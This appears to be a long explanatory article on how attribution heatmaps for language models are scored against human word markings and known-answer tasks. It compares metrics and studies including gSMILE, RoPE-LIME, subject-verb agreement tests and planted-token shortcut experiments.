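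Accuracy is the share of words on which the heatmap and the marking agree. They agree on "meaning" and on the four unmarked words:

accuracy = (1 + 4) / 6 = 0.83

F1 gives no credit for unmarked words that the heatmap leaves blank. It combines precision, the share of highlighted words that people marked (here 1 of 1), with recall, the share of marked words that the heatmap highlighted (here 1 of 2):

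F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one marked and one unmarked word in which the marked word has the higher score, with a tie usually counted as half. The example has 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs, and the marked word scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1.0. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

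Halving every score changes two of the three measures:

| Heatmap | "meaning" | "life" | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Every score halved | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Every score zero | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |

The halved heatmap ranks the words in the same order as before, but none of its scores reaches 0.5, so its accuracy and F1 are the same as those of a blank heatmap. The blank heatmap's accuracy is still two thirds, because people left two thirds of the words unmarked.

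This makes it hard to compare models, because their raw scores may be on different scales. In gSMILE, for example, a word's score depends on how far the output text moves when the prompt changes, so a model that words its answers almost identically every time would tend to get small scores. At a fixed threshold, it could get a low F1 even if it ranked the words in the same order as a more variable model. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a similar distortion in some deletion tests, where methods with larger average scores can get inflated results.

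Thresholds also cause errors in practice. The master's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2026) applies the method to image-editing models as well as language models. In one test of the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix, the average AUROC was 1.0, while accuracy was 0.957 and F1 was 0.917. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every marked word scored higher than every unmarked one, so the errors can only come from where the threshold fell. The thesis defines accuracy as the share of words whose score equals their 0-or-1 label, but the formula does not specify how to convert scores to 0 or 1.

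If each heatmap is divided by its largest score, halving every score no longer changes accuracy or F1, but a single extreme value can. Including the start token from the earlier example, which scores 2.0, lowers the score for "meaning" to 0.45, and F1 falls from 0.67 to 0 at the same threshold. Another remedy is to highlight a fixed number of top-ranked words. With two words highlighted, the original and halved heatmaps both match the marking perfectly.

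AUROC avoids the threshold but does not measure how visible a difference is. If "life" scored 0.101 and the unmarked words scored 0.100, AUROC would still be 1.0, although a reader would see one dark word and five equally pale ones. AUROC is also coarse for short prompts, because with eight pairs, one pair in the wrong order lowers it by 0.125.

### GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1

Dehghani and colleagues used all three measures to compare GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. The results below are from the October 2025 version of their paper, which they first posted in May 2025. They chose ten prompts, labelled each important word 1 and every other word 0, and produced heatmaps from 64 altered versions of each prompt. They also measured how stable the heatmaps were and how well gSMILE's linear surrogate fitted each model.

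| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stability (Jaccard index) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation over repeated runs (lower is better) | 0.0046 | 0.0663 | 0.0331 |
| Surrogate fit, weighted R² | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.697 |
| Surrogate error, weighted mean square (lower is better) | 0.0388 | 0.0368 | 0.0265 |

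Claude 2.1 ranks first on agreement with the marked words and last on stability. Llama 3.1 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on accuracy, clearly lower on F1, and the same on AUROC.

A difference in how many words the heatmaps highlight would explain the reversal between accuracy and F1. Let *t* be the share of all words that a heatmap correctly highlights and *e* the share it gets wrong, which is 1 minus accuracy. Then

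F1 = 2*t* / (2*t* + *e*), so *t* = F1 × *e* / (2 × (1 − F1))

This gives about 22% of words correctly highlighted for GPT-3.5, 8% for Llama 3.1 and 18% for Claude 2.1. All three models received the same prompts, so the share of words that people had marked was the same for each. That share must be at least the 22% that GPT-3.5's heatmaps correctly highlighted. It can be at most 32%, which is Llama 3.1's 8% plus its 24% error rate, if every error was a marked word that the heatmaps missed. The marked words that GPT-3.5's heatmaps missed therefore made up at most 10% of all words, and most of their errors were unmarked words that they highlighted. For Llama 3.1, most errors were marked words that its heatmaps left blank.

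These figures are estimates, because the formula is exact for one prompt but only rough for averages over ten prompts. They suggest that GPT-3.5's heatmaps highlighted at least twice as many words as Llama's, while both ranked the words equally well. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern if Llama's scores were generally smaller. By the same estimates, a blank heatmap would have an accuracy between 0.68 and 0.78, about as good as GPT-3.5's 0.70 and Llama's 0.76.

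The AUROC gap of 0.04 between Claude 2.1 and the other two models is small for a test of ten prompts. When another group ran gSMILE on 50 questions, the standard deviation of AUROC across questions was 0.18. With that much variation, an average over ten prompts would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the gap. Using the same prompts for every model cancels some of this variation, but how much depends on the scores for individual prompts.

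To test stability, Dehghani and colleagues added a meaningless token ("\*\*\*" in the thesis's description) to the end of each prompt and used the Jaccard index to compare the important words before and after. The index is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the important words changed from "meaning" and "life" to "meaning" and "what", the index would be 1/3. By this measure, the added token changed Claude 2.1's heatmaps more than GPT-3.5's.

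Dehghani and colleagues repeated runs for only one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?". They computed its heatmap ten times per model and measured the standard deviation of each word's score. GPT-3.5's scores varied least by a wide margin. But halving every score would also halve the standard deviation, so GPT-3.5 may have had more repeatable heatmaps, smaller scores, or both.

The surrogate results come from the same prompt with 32 altered versions. R² is the share of the variation in output shifts that the linear surrogate accounts for. GPT-3.5 has the highest R² and Claude 2.1 the lowest error, so the best model depends on the measure. The ranking also changes with the number of altered prompts. With 64, R² falls to 0.34 for GPT-3.5, 0.48 for Llama 3.1 and 0.37 for Claude 2.1, which puts Llama first. With 128, GPT-3.5 leads again with 0.45, while Claude 2.1 has 0.15. Elsewhere, the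 paper reports an R² of 0.721 instead of 0.697 for Claude 2.1 with 32 altered prompts, which would move it from last to first. The figures for the other two models are the same in both places.

A low R² also makes the heatmap less reliable, because the word scores describe only the part of the model's behaviour that the surrogate captured. The agreement scores are based on 64 altered prompts. With that number, the surrogate for "What is the meaning of life?" left at least half of the variation unexplained in every model.

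### The correlation with benchmark accuracy

Dehghani and colleagues found that models with higher published benchmark scores also had heatmaps that agreed better with the marked words. The Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and agreement was 0.994 when agreement was measured by AUROC, 0.804 by accuracy and 0.802 by F1, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They recommend AUROC for selecting models.

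Each correlation is based on three models. With three points, the usual significance test reduces to

*p* = (2/π) × arccos |*r*|

where *p* is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed. For *r* = 0.994 it is about 0.07, and for *r* = 0.804 about 0.4. A correlation of three points has to exceed 0.997 to pass the conventional 0.05 level. Picking the largest of three correlations makes the evidence weaker still.

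The correlation of 0.994 between AUROC and benchmark accuracy also depends on a tie. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 both have an AUROC of 0.84, so the AUROC column shows only that Claude 2.1 scored higher than the other two. Correlation ignores the units and starting point of a scale, so a column with 1 for models made by Anthropic and 0 for the others would have the same correlation with benchmark accuracy. With three models, the one with the best heatmaps would have a one in three chance of also having the best benchmark score if it were picked at random.

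The benchmark figures also come from different benchmarks. GPT-3.5's 70.0 is a leaderboard result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Llama 3.1's 68.8 is an average reported by the evaluation site Vals.ai, and Claude's figure is from Anthropic's own documentation. Differences between the tests could easily explain the 1.2-point gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1.

Even a strong correlation between benchmark accuracy and AUROC across hundreds of models would not measure faithfulness, although Dehghani and colleagues call it that. Neither score involves checking whether the highlighted words influenced the model. If a very capable model relied on words that nobody marked, a faithful heatmap would have a low AUROC and weaken the correlation. A heatmap that always highlighted the words people expect would strengthen the correlation while misrepresenting the model.

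The results also cannot show an effect of architecture, because the three vendors' models differ in training and other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the detailed designs of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, so outsiders cannot tell how those designs differ from Llama's.

Dehghani's thesis, dated September 2025 and published online in February 2026, has the same nine accuracy, F1 and AUROC scores but does not report a correlation with benchmarks. It adds the limitation that gSMILE mostly removes words outright, which can distort a sentence or push a model outside its normal range. This matters for comparing models because one that asks for clarification when given "What is the of?" will shift its output much further than one that guesses the missing words, even if both use the intact prompt in the same way.

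*Geo-SMILE* (2026), which extends the method to geographical data, traces these measures to a 2020 benchmark by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues. That benchmark scored attribution accuracy as AUROC against a known reference. Dehghani and colleagues kept the measure but replaced the reference with words that people considered important.

### The same method on other prompts

In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) tested gSMILE independently. They took 50 questions from MMLU's miscellaneous category, marked the five most influential words in each by hand, and ran gSMILE on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with 60 altered prompts per question. The average AUROC was 0.431, with an F1 of 0.368.

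An AUROC below 0.5 means that marked words tended to score lower than unmarked ones. Reversing every ranking would have given 0.569. The sign of gSMILE's coefficients may have been reversed, or gpt-4o-mini may have relied on words other than the five that people marked. The average alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Dehghani and colleagues' lowest AUROC was 0.84, so the same method scored about 0.4 lower when the model, the prompts and the people marking words were different. Because all three changed, it would be a mistake to attribute the drop to gpt-4o-mini. The drop is ten times the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which shows how much the test conditions can matter.

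Picov and Goru's own method, RoPE-LIME, did better, with an AUROC of 0.563 and an F1 of 0.508. But it also used a different model, the open Qwen-8B, so the improvement could come from either the method or the model. RoPE-LIME is meant to explain closed models. It gives the closed model's finished answer to a smaller open model and measures how much less probable that answer becomes when parts of the prompt are missing. This is cheaper because the closed model runs only once. However, the scores describe which words the smaller model uses to predict the answer. They can match human markings better and still be a poor guide to why the closed model produced that answer.

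The length of the input also affects the score. Picov and Goru tested RoPE-LIME on HotpotQA, a set of questions in which people marked the sentences containing the supporting facts. They chose the best sampling settings separately for each length. For inputs of two or three sentences, the average AUROC was 0.891 and F1 was 0.927. For nine to eleven sentences, AUROC fell to 0.622 and F1 to 0.455. Scores rose again for longer inputs, but that group had only 24 questions. The model was the same in every group, so two models tested on prompts of different lengths could get very different scores even if their heatmaps were equally good.

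### Larger and more accurate models

An earlier study came closer to a controlled comparison and found no sign that better models have more human-like heatmaps. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) used LIME to explain four sizes of DeBERTaV3, an encoder in the same broad family as BERT. The models ranged from 22 million to 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

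In two of Heyen and colleagues' datasets, people had marked words in the text. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In CoS-e, it chooses among five answers to a common-sense question. Heyen and colleagues scored 100 heatmaps per model on each dataset by intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. This is the number of words both highlighted in the heatmap and marked by people, divided by the number highlighted, marked, or both.

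They selected the top-ranked 19% of words in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-e, matching the average length of the human markings. Because they used ranks instead of a score threshold, a model with smaller scores was not at a disadvantage.

| Model size | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI IoU | CoS-e accuracy | CoS-e IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.920 | 0.282 | 0.331 | 0.233 |
| Small | 0.922 | 0.259 | 0.336 | 0.231 |
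| Base | 0.931 | 0.254 | 0.359 | 0.235 |
| Large | 0.932 | 0.256 | 0.378 | 0.230 |

"Accuracy" in this table refers to the models' answers. It rose with model size on both datasets, while agreement with the human markings stayed flat. On e-SNLI the smallest model had the highest IoU, although the difference is about as large as its standard error.

The e-SNLI result is weak evidence by itself, because the models' accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy varied more on CoS-e, by 4.7 points, and there was still no trend. These results don't rule out a relationship among much larger models, but they are evidence against using heatmap agreement as a proxy for a model's quality.

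Heyen and colleagues suggest that the flat IoU indicates a mismatch between LIME's heatmaps and the models' internal processes. This follows only if a better model relies more on the words people marked. A larger model might instead be more accurate because it uses other words, and then a faithful heatmap would show no gain in IoU. They acknowledge that their comprehensiveness scores, from tests that delete the highest-scored words, are evidence against a mismatch because they rise with model size.

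### Human markings and newer models

Comparisons across more recent models also find that agreement varies with the task and does not simply follow accuracy. The revised version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) covers Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B, both released in 2025, alongside Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Brandl and Eberle asked each model to classify a text and, if the answer was right, asked it to list the words that supported it. The model generates this list, called a self-explanation, as ordinary text without an attribution method, but the list can be scored against human markings in the same way as a heatmap.

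Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa to F1, because F1 rises with the share of selected words even when the selection is random. If people mark half the words in a text and a program highlights half at random, precision and recall both average about 0.5, and so does F1. If both select a tenth of the words, F1 is about 0.1. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

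In the running example, people marked 2 of 6 words and the heatmap highlighted 1 of 6. By chance, they would agree on (2/6 × 1/6) + (4/6 × 5/6) = 0.61 of the words. They agree on 0.83, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.61) / 0.39 = 0.57. A blank heatmap has a kappa of 0, which is fairer than its accuracy of 0.67. But kappa still needs a threshold, and the halved heatmap also gets 0.

On short English film reviews, all four models classified nearly every text correctly, and most kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. On Danish translations, Mistral's classification score was still 0.96 but its kappa was only 0.32, and Gemma3's were 0.94 and 0.33. So classifying the Danish texts well did not guarantee that a model would choose the same words as Danish speakers. However, different people marked the texts in each language, so part of the drop in kappa may come from differences between the annotators.

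The contrast was sharper for news articles, which averaged 945 tokens and in which the models had to detect signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Gemma3 had the lowest average classification score of the four models, 0.52 against 0.64 for Llama3, yet these two agreed most with the human markings. Brandl and Eberle call this surprising, but they measured agreement only on texts that a model classified correctly. A weaker model might get only the easier articles right, and people and models probably agree more on those.

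The subject of the articles also made a large difference. For "abuse of vulnerability", all four models had kappas between 0.12 and 0.17. For "excessive overtime", which has obvious keywords such as "hours" and "day", they had kappas between 0.21 and 0.48. A model tested only on overtime articles could appear far more human-like than the same model tested only on vulnerability articles.

A low score is less informative because people also disagree about which words to mark. Brandl and Eberle recruited three people to mark evidence for and against 104 claims about climate change, all following the same instructions. The average kappa between two of these people was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma3 reached 0.24 against their combined markings, two thirds of the average between people, while the other models were between 0.12 and 0.18.

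The combined marking also hides disagreement. For one set of English film reviews, about eight people marked each text, and Brandl and Eberle used a cut-off of one half to decide which words counted as marked. If five of eight people chose one word and three chose another, only the first would count. A heatmap that gave the two words similar scores would reflect the annotators' views quite well, but the scoring would treat one of those scores as an error.

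Brandl and Eberle also computed heatmaps with gradient × input and relevance propagation. The top-scoring tokens were often start markers, which annotators never see. Others were publishers' names, dates and places. Human markings contained more words from the story, such as "victims", "poverty" and "factory". If a scorer keeps the start marker, the marker takes up a highlighted place that could have gone to a word people marked.

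### Whether a heatmap should match human markings

Resck and colleagues argue for plausible explanations. Someone who trains a text classifier usually has a clear idea of what a valid reason looks like. For a hate-speech detector, it would be the abusive phrase rather than an incidental word nearby. A moderator who has to justify removing a post needs reasons that other people can understand. Human markings provide a direct, repeatable test of whether a heatmap gives such reasons, but they don't test whether it helps people make better decisions.

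Human markings can also help find mistakes. If a model classifies a film review as positive and the heatmap highlights "the" and "of" instead of "great movie", either the heatmap is wrong or the model is using a strange cue.

The objection is that a model may rely on the wrong words, and a heatmap ought to show this. Suppose a forced-labour classifier has learned that articles from a certain news agency usually describe abuses, and it classifies most articles correctly by relying on the agency's name. A faithful heatmap would highlight the name, which no annotator would mark. This would lower the heatmap's AUROC and F1, even though it would be the most useful heatmap for an auditor. Brandl and Eberle likewise hold that a good explanation should reflect the strategy a model has learned, even when people find that strategy unintuitive.

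The words people mark show what they consider good reasons for an answer, which may not be what led them to it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a paper about written justifications, cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly manipulated.

Developers can also train a model so that its heatmaps match human markings more closely. Resck and colleagues added a second training objective that rewards the model for recognising the correct class from only the words people marked and penalises it for doing so from random words. They tested it on small versions of BERT and on a much simpler classifier. With the architecture unchanged, this training made the heatmaps more plausible, often with little loss in classification performance.

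Resck and colleagues kept the heatmap out of the training objective so that a model would not learn to manipulate the explanation method instead of changing its reasoning. A less scrupulous developer, or one competing on a public ranking of heatmap scores, could include the heatmap.

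## Scoring heatmaps on tasks with a known answer

Human markings record which words people find convincing, but a model may have used different ones. Researchers can do without these markings by building a task in which only certain words can determine the answer. They first confirm that the model solves the task, then check whether the heatmap highlights those words.

Many tasks with a known answer come from grammar. In "The keys to the old cabinet ___ rusty", the missing verb has to be "are", because "keys" is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". If a model reliably chooses "are" in sentences like this, a heatmap of its choice should highlight "keys".

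### Coloured shapes

Some of the scores for these tests come from research on images. In an older test, the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its highest-scored pixel lies on the object that the model named. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes two problems with this test. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a program that always points at the centre does well. Image classifiers also use the background, and some have reported sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful heatmap of that mistake would highlight the grass and so fail the test.

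To avoid these problems, they used computer-generated scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The background contains no information, and a different question about the same picture should produce a different heatmap.

Nearly 40,000 of Arras, Osman and Samek's questions concern a single object, so it is obvious which object to mark as relevant. Another 100,000 are more complicated. If a question asks about objects the same size as the brown sphere, the relevant objects could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the objects that match it, or everything a program would examine to reach the answer. The researchers saw no unique way to decide, even when the answer was known, so they made a separate marking for each interpretation.

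They also introduced relevance mass accuracy, the share of a heatmap's total score that falls inside the marked area. It needs no threshold, and a heatmap can score well without covering the whole object.

### Three scores for the running example

Researchers now use relevance mass accuracy on text, along with two scores based on rank:

- **Pointing game, top *k*:** 1 if at least one of the *k* highest-scored words is in the reference marking, otherwise 0.
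- **Mean reciprocal rank:** 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed marked word, averaged over all the inputs.
- **Relevance mass accuracy:** the sum of the positive scores on marked words, divided by the sum of all positive scores.

In "What is the meaning of life?", the marked word "meaning" ranks first, so the pointing game score and the reciprocal rank are both 1. The scores of the marked words add up to 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.3, and the scores of all six words add up to 1.6, so the relevance mass accuracy is 1.3/1.6 = 0.81.

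| Heatmap | Pointing game, top 2 | Reciprocal rank | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Every score halved | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| "life" lowered to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Start token added, with a score of 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

Halving every raw score leaves the two rank-based scores unchanged, whereas it reduced F1 to zero at a fixed threshold. This helps when comparing models whose raw scores are on different scales. But whether the heatmap found "life" barely affects the rank-based scores, because one marked word is enough for a high score. They suit tasks in which a single word determines the answer.

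Relevance mass depends on the length of the input. A heatmap that gave all six words the same score would be uninformative, but it would still get 2/6 = 0.33. On a 30-word prompt with two marked words, a uniform heatmap would get 2/30 = 0.07.

### Choosing the form of a verb

Five years after the test with coloured shapes, Arras and colleagues applied these scores to subject-verb agreement in about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia. Every sentence has at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in the example above. A grammar parser identified the subject, which served as the reference marking. The heatmaps explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so they should highlight the words that determine the choice between "is" and "are" rather than words that only indicate that a verb is needed.

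The six models chose the right form in 92% to 97% of sentences, and Arras and colleagues scored only the heatmaps for those correct choices. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | none | none | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
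| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

Which model scores highest depends on the heatmap method. Among the smaller versions of the models, Llama comes first with AttnLRP, GPT-2 with LRP and BERT with plain gradients. Each method also has the same top model in the top-2 pointing game. A researcher who tried only one of these methods could have reported any of the three models as the easiest to explain, depending on the method. ALTI-Logit can't be used to compare all three because it has no BERT version.

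Comparing the two sizes of each model is cleaner, since they share a tokeniser and received the same inputs. In all three pairs, the larger model chose the right verb slightly more often. The larger model's AttnLRP heatmaps were worse for BERT and Llama but better for GPT-2, so here too a more accurate model did not reliably have more accurate heatmaps.

Comparisons between families also have to account for chance. BERT's inputs were nearly three times as long on average, so random scores did much worse on BERT. More than one correction is reasonable, and the choice affects the result. The next table uses relevance mass for the AttnLRP heatmaps.

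| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass | 0.260 | 0.318 | 0.387 |
| Random scores | 0.040 | 0.151 | 0.127 |
| Relevance mass divided by chance | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| (Relevance mass − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Every row uses the same heatmaps, but BERT ranks last on the raw score, first when the score is divided by the chance level, and second when it is corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa.

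Arras and colleagues tried a fourth measure, per-token accuracy, which counts a word as correct if it is marked and scores above zero, or is unmarked and scores zero or below. Random scores get 0.50 on this measure. AttnLRP, the best method for Llama by the other measures, got only 0.38 on the 1-billion-parameter model. Gradient × input, one of the worst methods by the other measures, came first on all six models. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a wrong assumption, because a good method can give small positive scores to words that don't decide the answer.

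ALTI-Logit gives high scores to Llama's start token, which lowers its relevance mass. On the 1-billion-parameter model, ALTI-Logit's relevance mass was 0.288, compared with 0.387 for AttnLRP. The start token probably does not explain the whole difference, because ALTI-Logit also did worse on the top-2 pointing game, scoring 0.690 to AttnLRP's 0.884. A method can pass that test even when it ranks the start token first, as long as it ranks the subject second.

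Errors in the marking can matter more than any of this. The researchers who developed ALTI-Logit had already built a similar test, but they marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. In "When the rain stops, the keys to the cabinet are wet", that rule marks "rain" instead of "keys". They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues marked the right subject and got 0.81, an increase twice as large as the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on the same model. The new marking still has some errors because the parser makes mistakes.

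### Arithmetic problems with filler

Agreement tests involve a single word of output, so they can't show whether a heatmap follows a chain of reasoning. Walker and Ewetz tested this with school arithmetic problems of at least three sentences, into which they inserted the filler "Unrelated sentence." The model wrote out its solution, and the heatmap explained the last sentence, which contained the answer. The original sentences served as the reference marking.

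They scored the heatmaps by attribution coverage. If a problem has *n* useful sentences, an equal division of the total score would give each of them 1/*n*. Attribution coverage is the fraction of useful sentences whose share of the total lies between half and one and a half times that amount:

1/(2*n*) ≤ share ≤ 3/(2*n*)

The pens problem has three sentences, so each share has to be between 0.17 and 0.50. Suppose that "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens" gets 0.55, "She gives away 2" gets 0.25, "How many are left?" gets 0.10, and two filler sentences get 0.05 each. The first share is too high and the third too low, so coverage is 1/3, although the relevance mass is 0.90. If the model relied mostly on the first sentence, a faithful heatmap would get a lower coverage score for showing that.

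A heatmap can also get the best possible coverage without distinguishing the useful sentences from the filler. One that gave all five sentences 0.20 would have a coverage of 1, because 0.20 is inside the range. The same is true whenever useful sentences alternate with filler, as they do in Walker and Ewetz's worked example. High coverage therefore shows that a heatmap spread its scores fairly evenly over the useful sentences, but not that it left the filler white.

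The table gives average coverage for four models. The first number in each cell is for row attribution, Walker and Ewetz's term for counting direct influence only. The second is for CAGE, which also counts influence through the reasoning trace.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
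| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Replacing sentences | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE increased coverage in 17 of the 20 cases, and its losses were small. The three methods that replace text gained the most.

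The ranking of the models depends on the method. Llama 8B is by far the worst by the direct scores from integrated gradients, with 0.160 against 0.582 for Qwen 8B. It is the best by context length probing, which replaces sentences and measures how far the model's predictions shift, but its lead of 0.441 to 0.423 is only about one standard error, so the two models are effectively tied. The gap of 0.42 by integrated gradients is around 19 standard errors, so sampling noise can't explain the disagreement between the methods.

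Architecture is an unlikely explanation for the result, since Llama 3B scored well with integrated gradients. One possible cause, which Walker and Ewetz did not test, is the baseline. If the end-of-sequence embedding is a poor stand-in for "no information" in Llama 8B, the heatmaps would be less accurate even though the model's reasoning was unchanged.

Adding indirect influence can also change which model ranks first. When the method replaces whole sentences, Qwen 4B moves from last with direct influence alone to first with CAGE, although the four models' CAGE scores are within 0.022 of each other.

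*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies the design to questions about longer passages. It joins two text segments, the second of which contains the answer, and scores heatmaps by how they divide attribution between the two. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the words in the second segment that they selected as necessary. This is much cheaper than human marking, but the exact words marked again depend on judgment, in this case that of another model.

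### Reaching the answer by another route

The main weakness of all these tests is that a model can get the right answer without using the evidence the designer had in mind. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an image classifier trained on just two pictures, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. One picture contained rectangles and the other round shapes, so either object was enough to tell them apart. The trained network classified both pictures correctly. It was still right every time when shown the edge objects alone, but with the centre objects alone it was right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

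A designer who had marked both objects would penalise a faithful heatmap of this network for leaving the centre white. The experiment used only two training pictures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The verb test is open to the same objection. In "These keys to the cabinet are rusty", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural, but the marking contains only the subject. BERT also receives the words after the verb, so in "The keys to the cabinet ___ missing their labels" it could use "their". Its lower relevance mass might therefore partly reflect real use of words that GPT-2 and Llama never received. The high accuracy of all six models doesn't rule this out, since these clues also lead to the right answer.

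Researchers can narrow the possibilities by planting the evidence themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up tokens to film reviews and online comments and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive", whatever the review says. In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. They trained models on the original texts plus 20% more with planted tokens, then made two checks:

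1. On a test set in which every text had planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time.
2. Models trained only on the original texts got 50% on the same test set, so nothing else in those texts gave the label away.

These checks give much stronger evidence than high accuracy alone that a model uses the planted tokens. With a single planted token, the model is unlikely to be finding the label another way. With an ordered pair, its use of both tokens is slightly less certain, because whichever token comes first already reveals the label, and the model might depend on that one much more than on the other.

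### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues choose their network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they know what it computes. Their main network counts the pixels of each colour in a picture and names the most common foreground colour. Every foreground pixel affects the output equally, so the design determines the correct heatmap.

Scoring heatmaps on tasks with a known answer exposes failures that would otherwise be hard to attribute to the method. Integrated gradients failed one such test when it started from a black image, the usual default, but passed when it started from the network's actual background colour, a dark grey only 20 steps out of 255 from black in each colour channel. Nobody knows the equivalent of the right background colour for a trained language model, which makes the poor result for Llama 8B harder to interpret.

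The colour counter has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, but it is an image network with no attention, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network. They treat the test as a sanity check. A method that fails on a network this simple is not reliable in general, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

Similar tools exist for transformers. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the program fully describes the mechanism. Its developers advise treating success on such models as a "minimum bar", because compiled models are always simpler than real ones and store information unusually neatly. An attribution method could do well by exploiting that neatness, or do badly because it relies on something that only trained models have. A later collection pairs 86 programs with transformers that are meant to be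 more realistic, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). These transformers learn their weights through training that forces them to keep the program's mechanism. All of these networks are still far simpler than a model that writes a page of reasoning.

### Comparing models on the same task

A known-answer task gives every model the same problem and the same reference marking, which removes disagreements between annotators. It also lets researchers confirm that each model can do the task. But the score still depends on how good the attribution method is, what the model does, and how well the method suits that model.

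The planted tokens almost isolate the last of these. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in order and updates a memory at each word. Both models had learned to use the planted tokens almost perfectly. The scores below show the share of planted tokens that the heatmap ranked at the top for short film reviews.

| Method | Planted evidence | LSTM | BERT |
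|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | one token | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | ordered pair | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Length of the gradient | one token | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Length of the gradient | ordered pair | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The LSTM looks far easier to explain than BERT with gradient × input, but with the length of the gradient, BERT is slightly ahead on single tokens and far ahead on pairs. In the first row, both networks depend on the same single token and get nearly every answer right, so the gap between 1.00 and 0.29 must come mostly from how well gradient × input works on each network.

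Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged. Small details of the calculation also matter. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the single-token score from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each result comes from one training run, but for single tokens, the pattern for gradient × input was the same in all three datasets.

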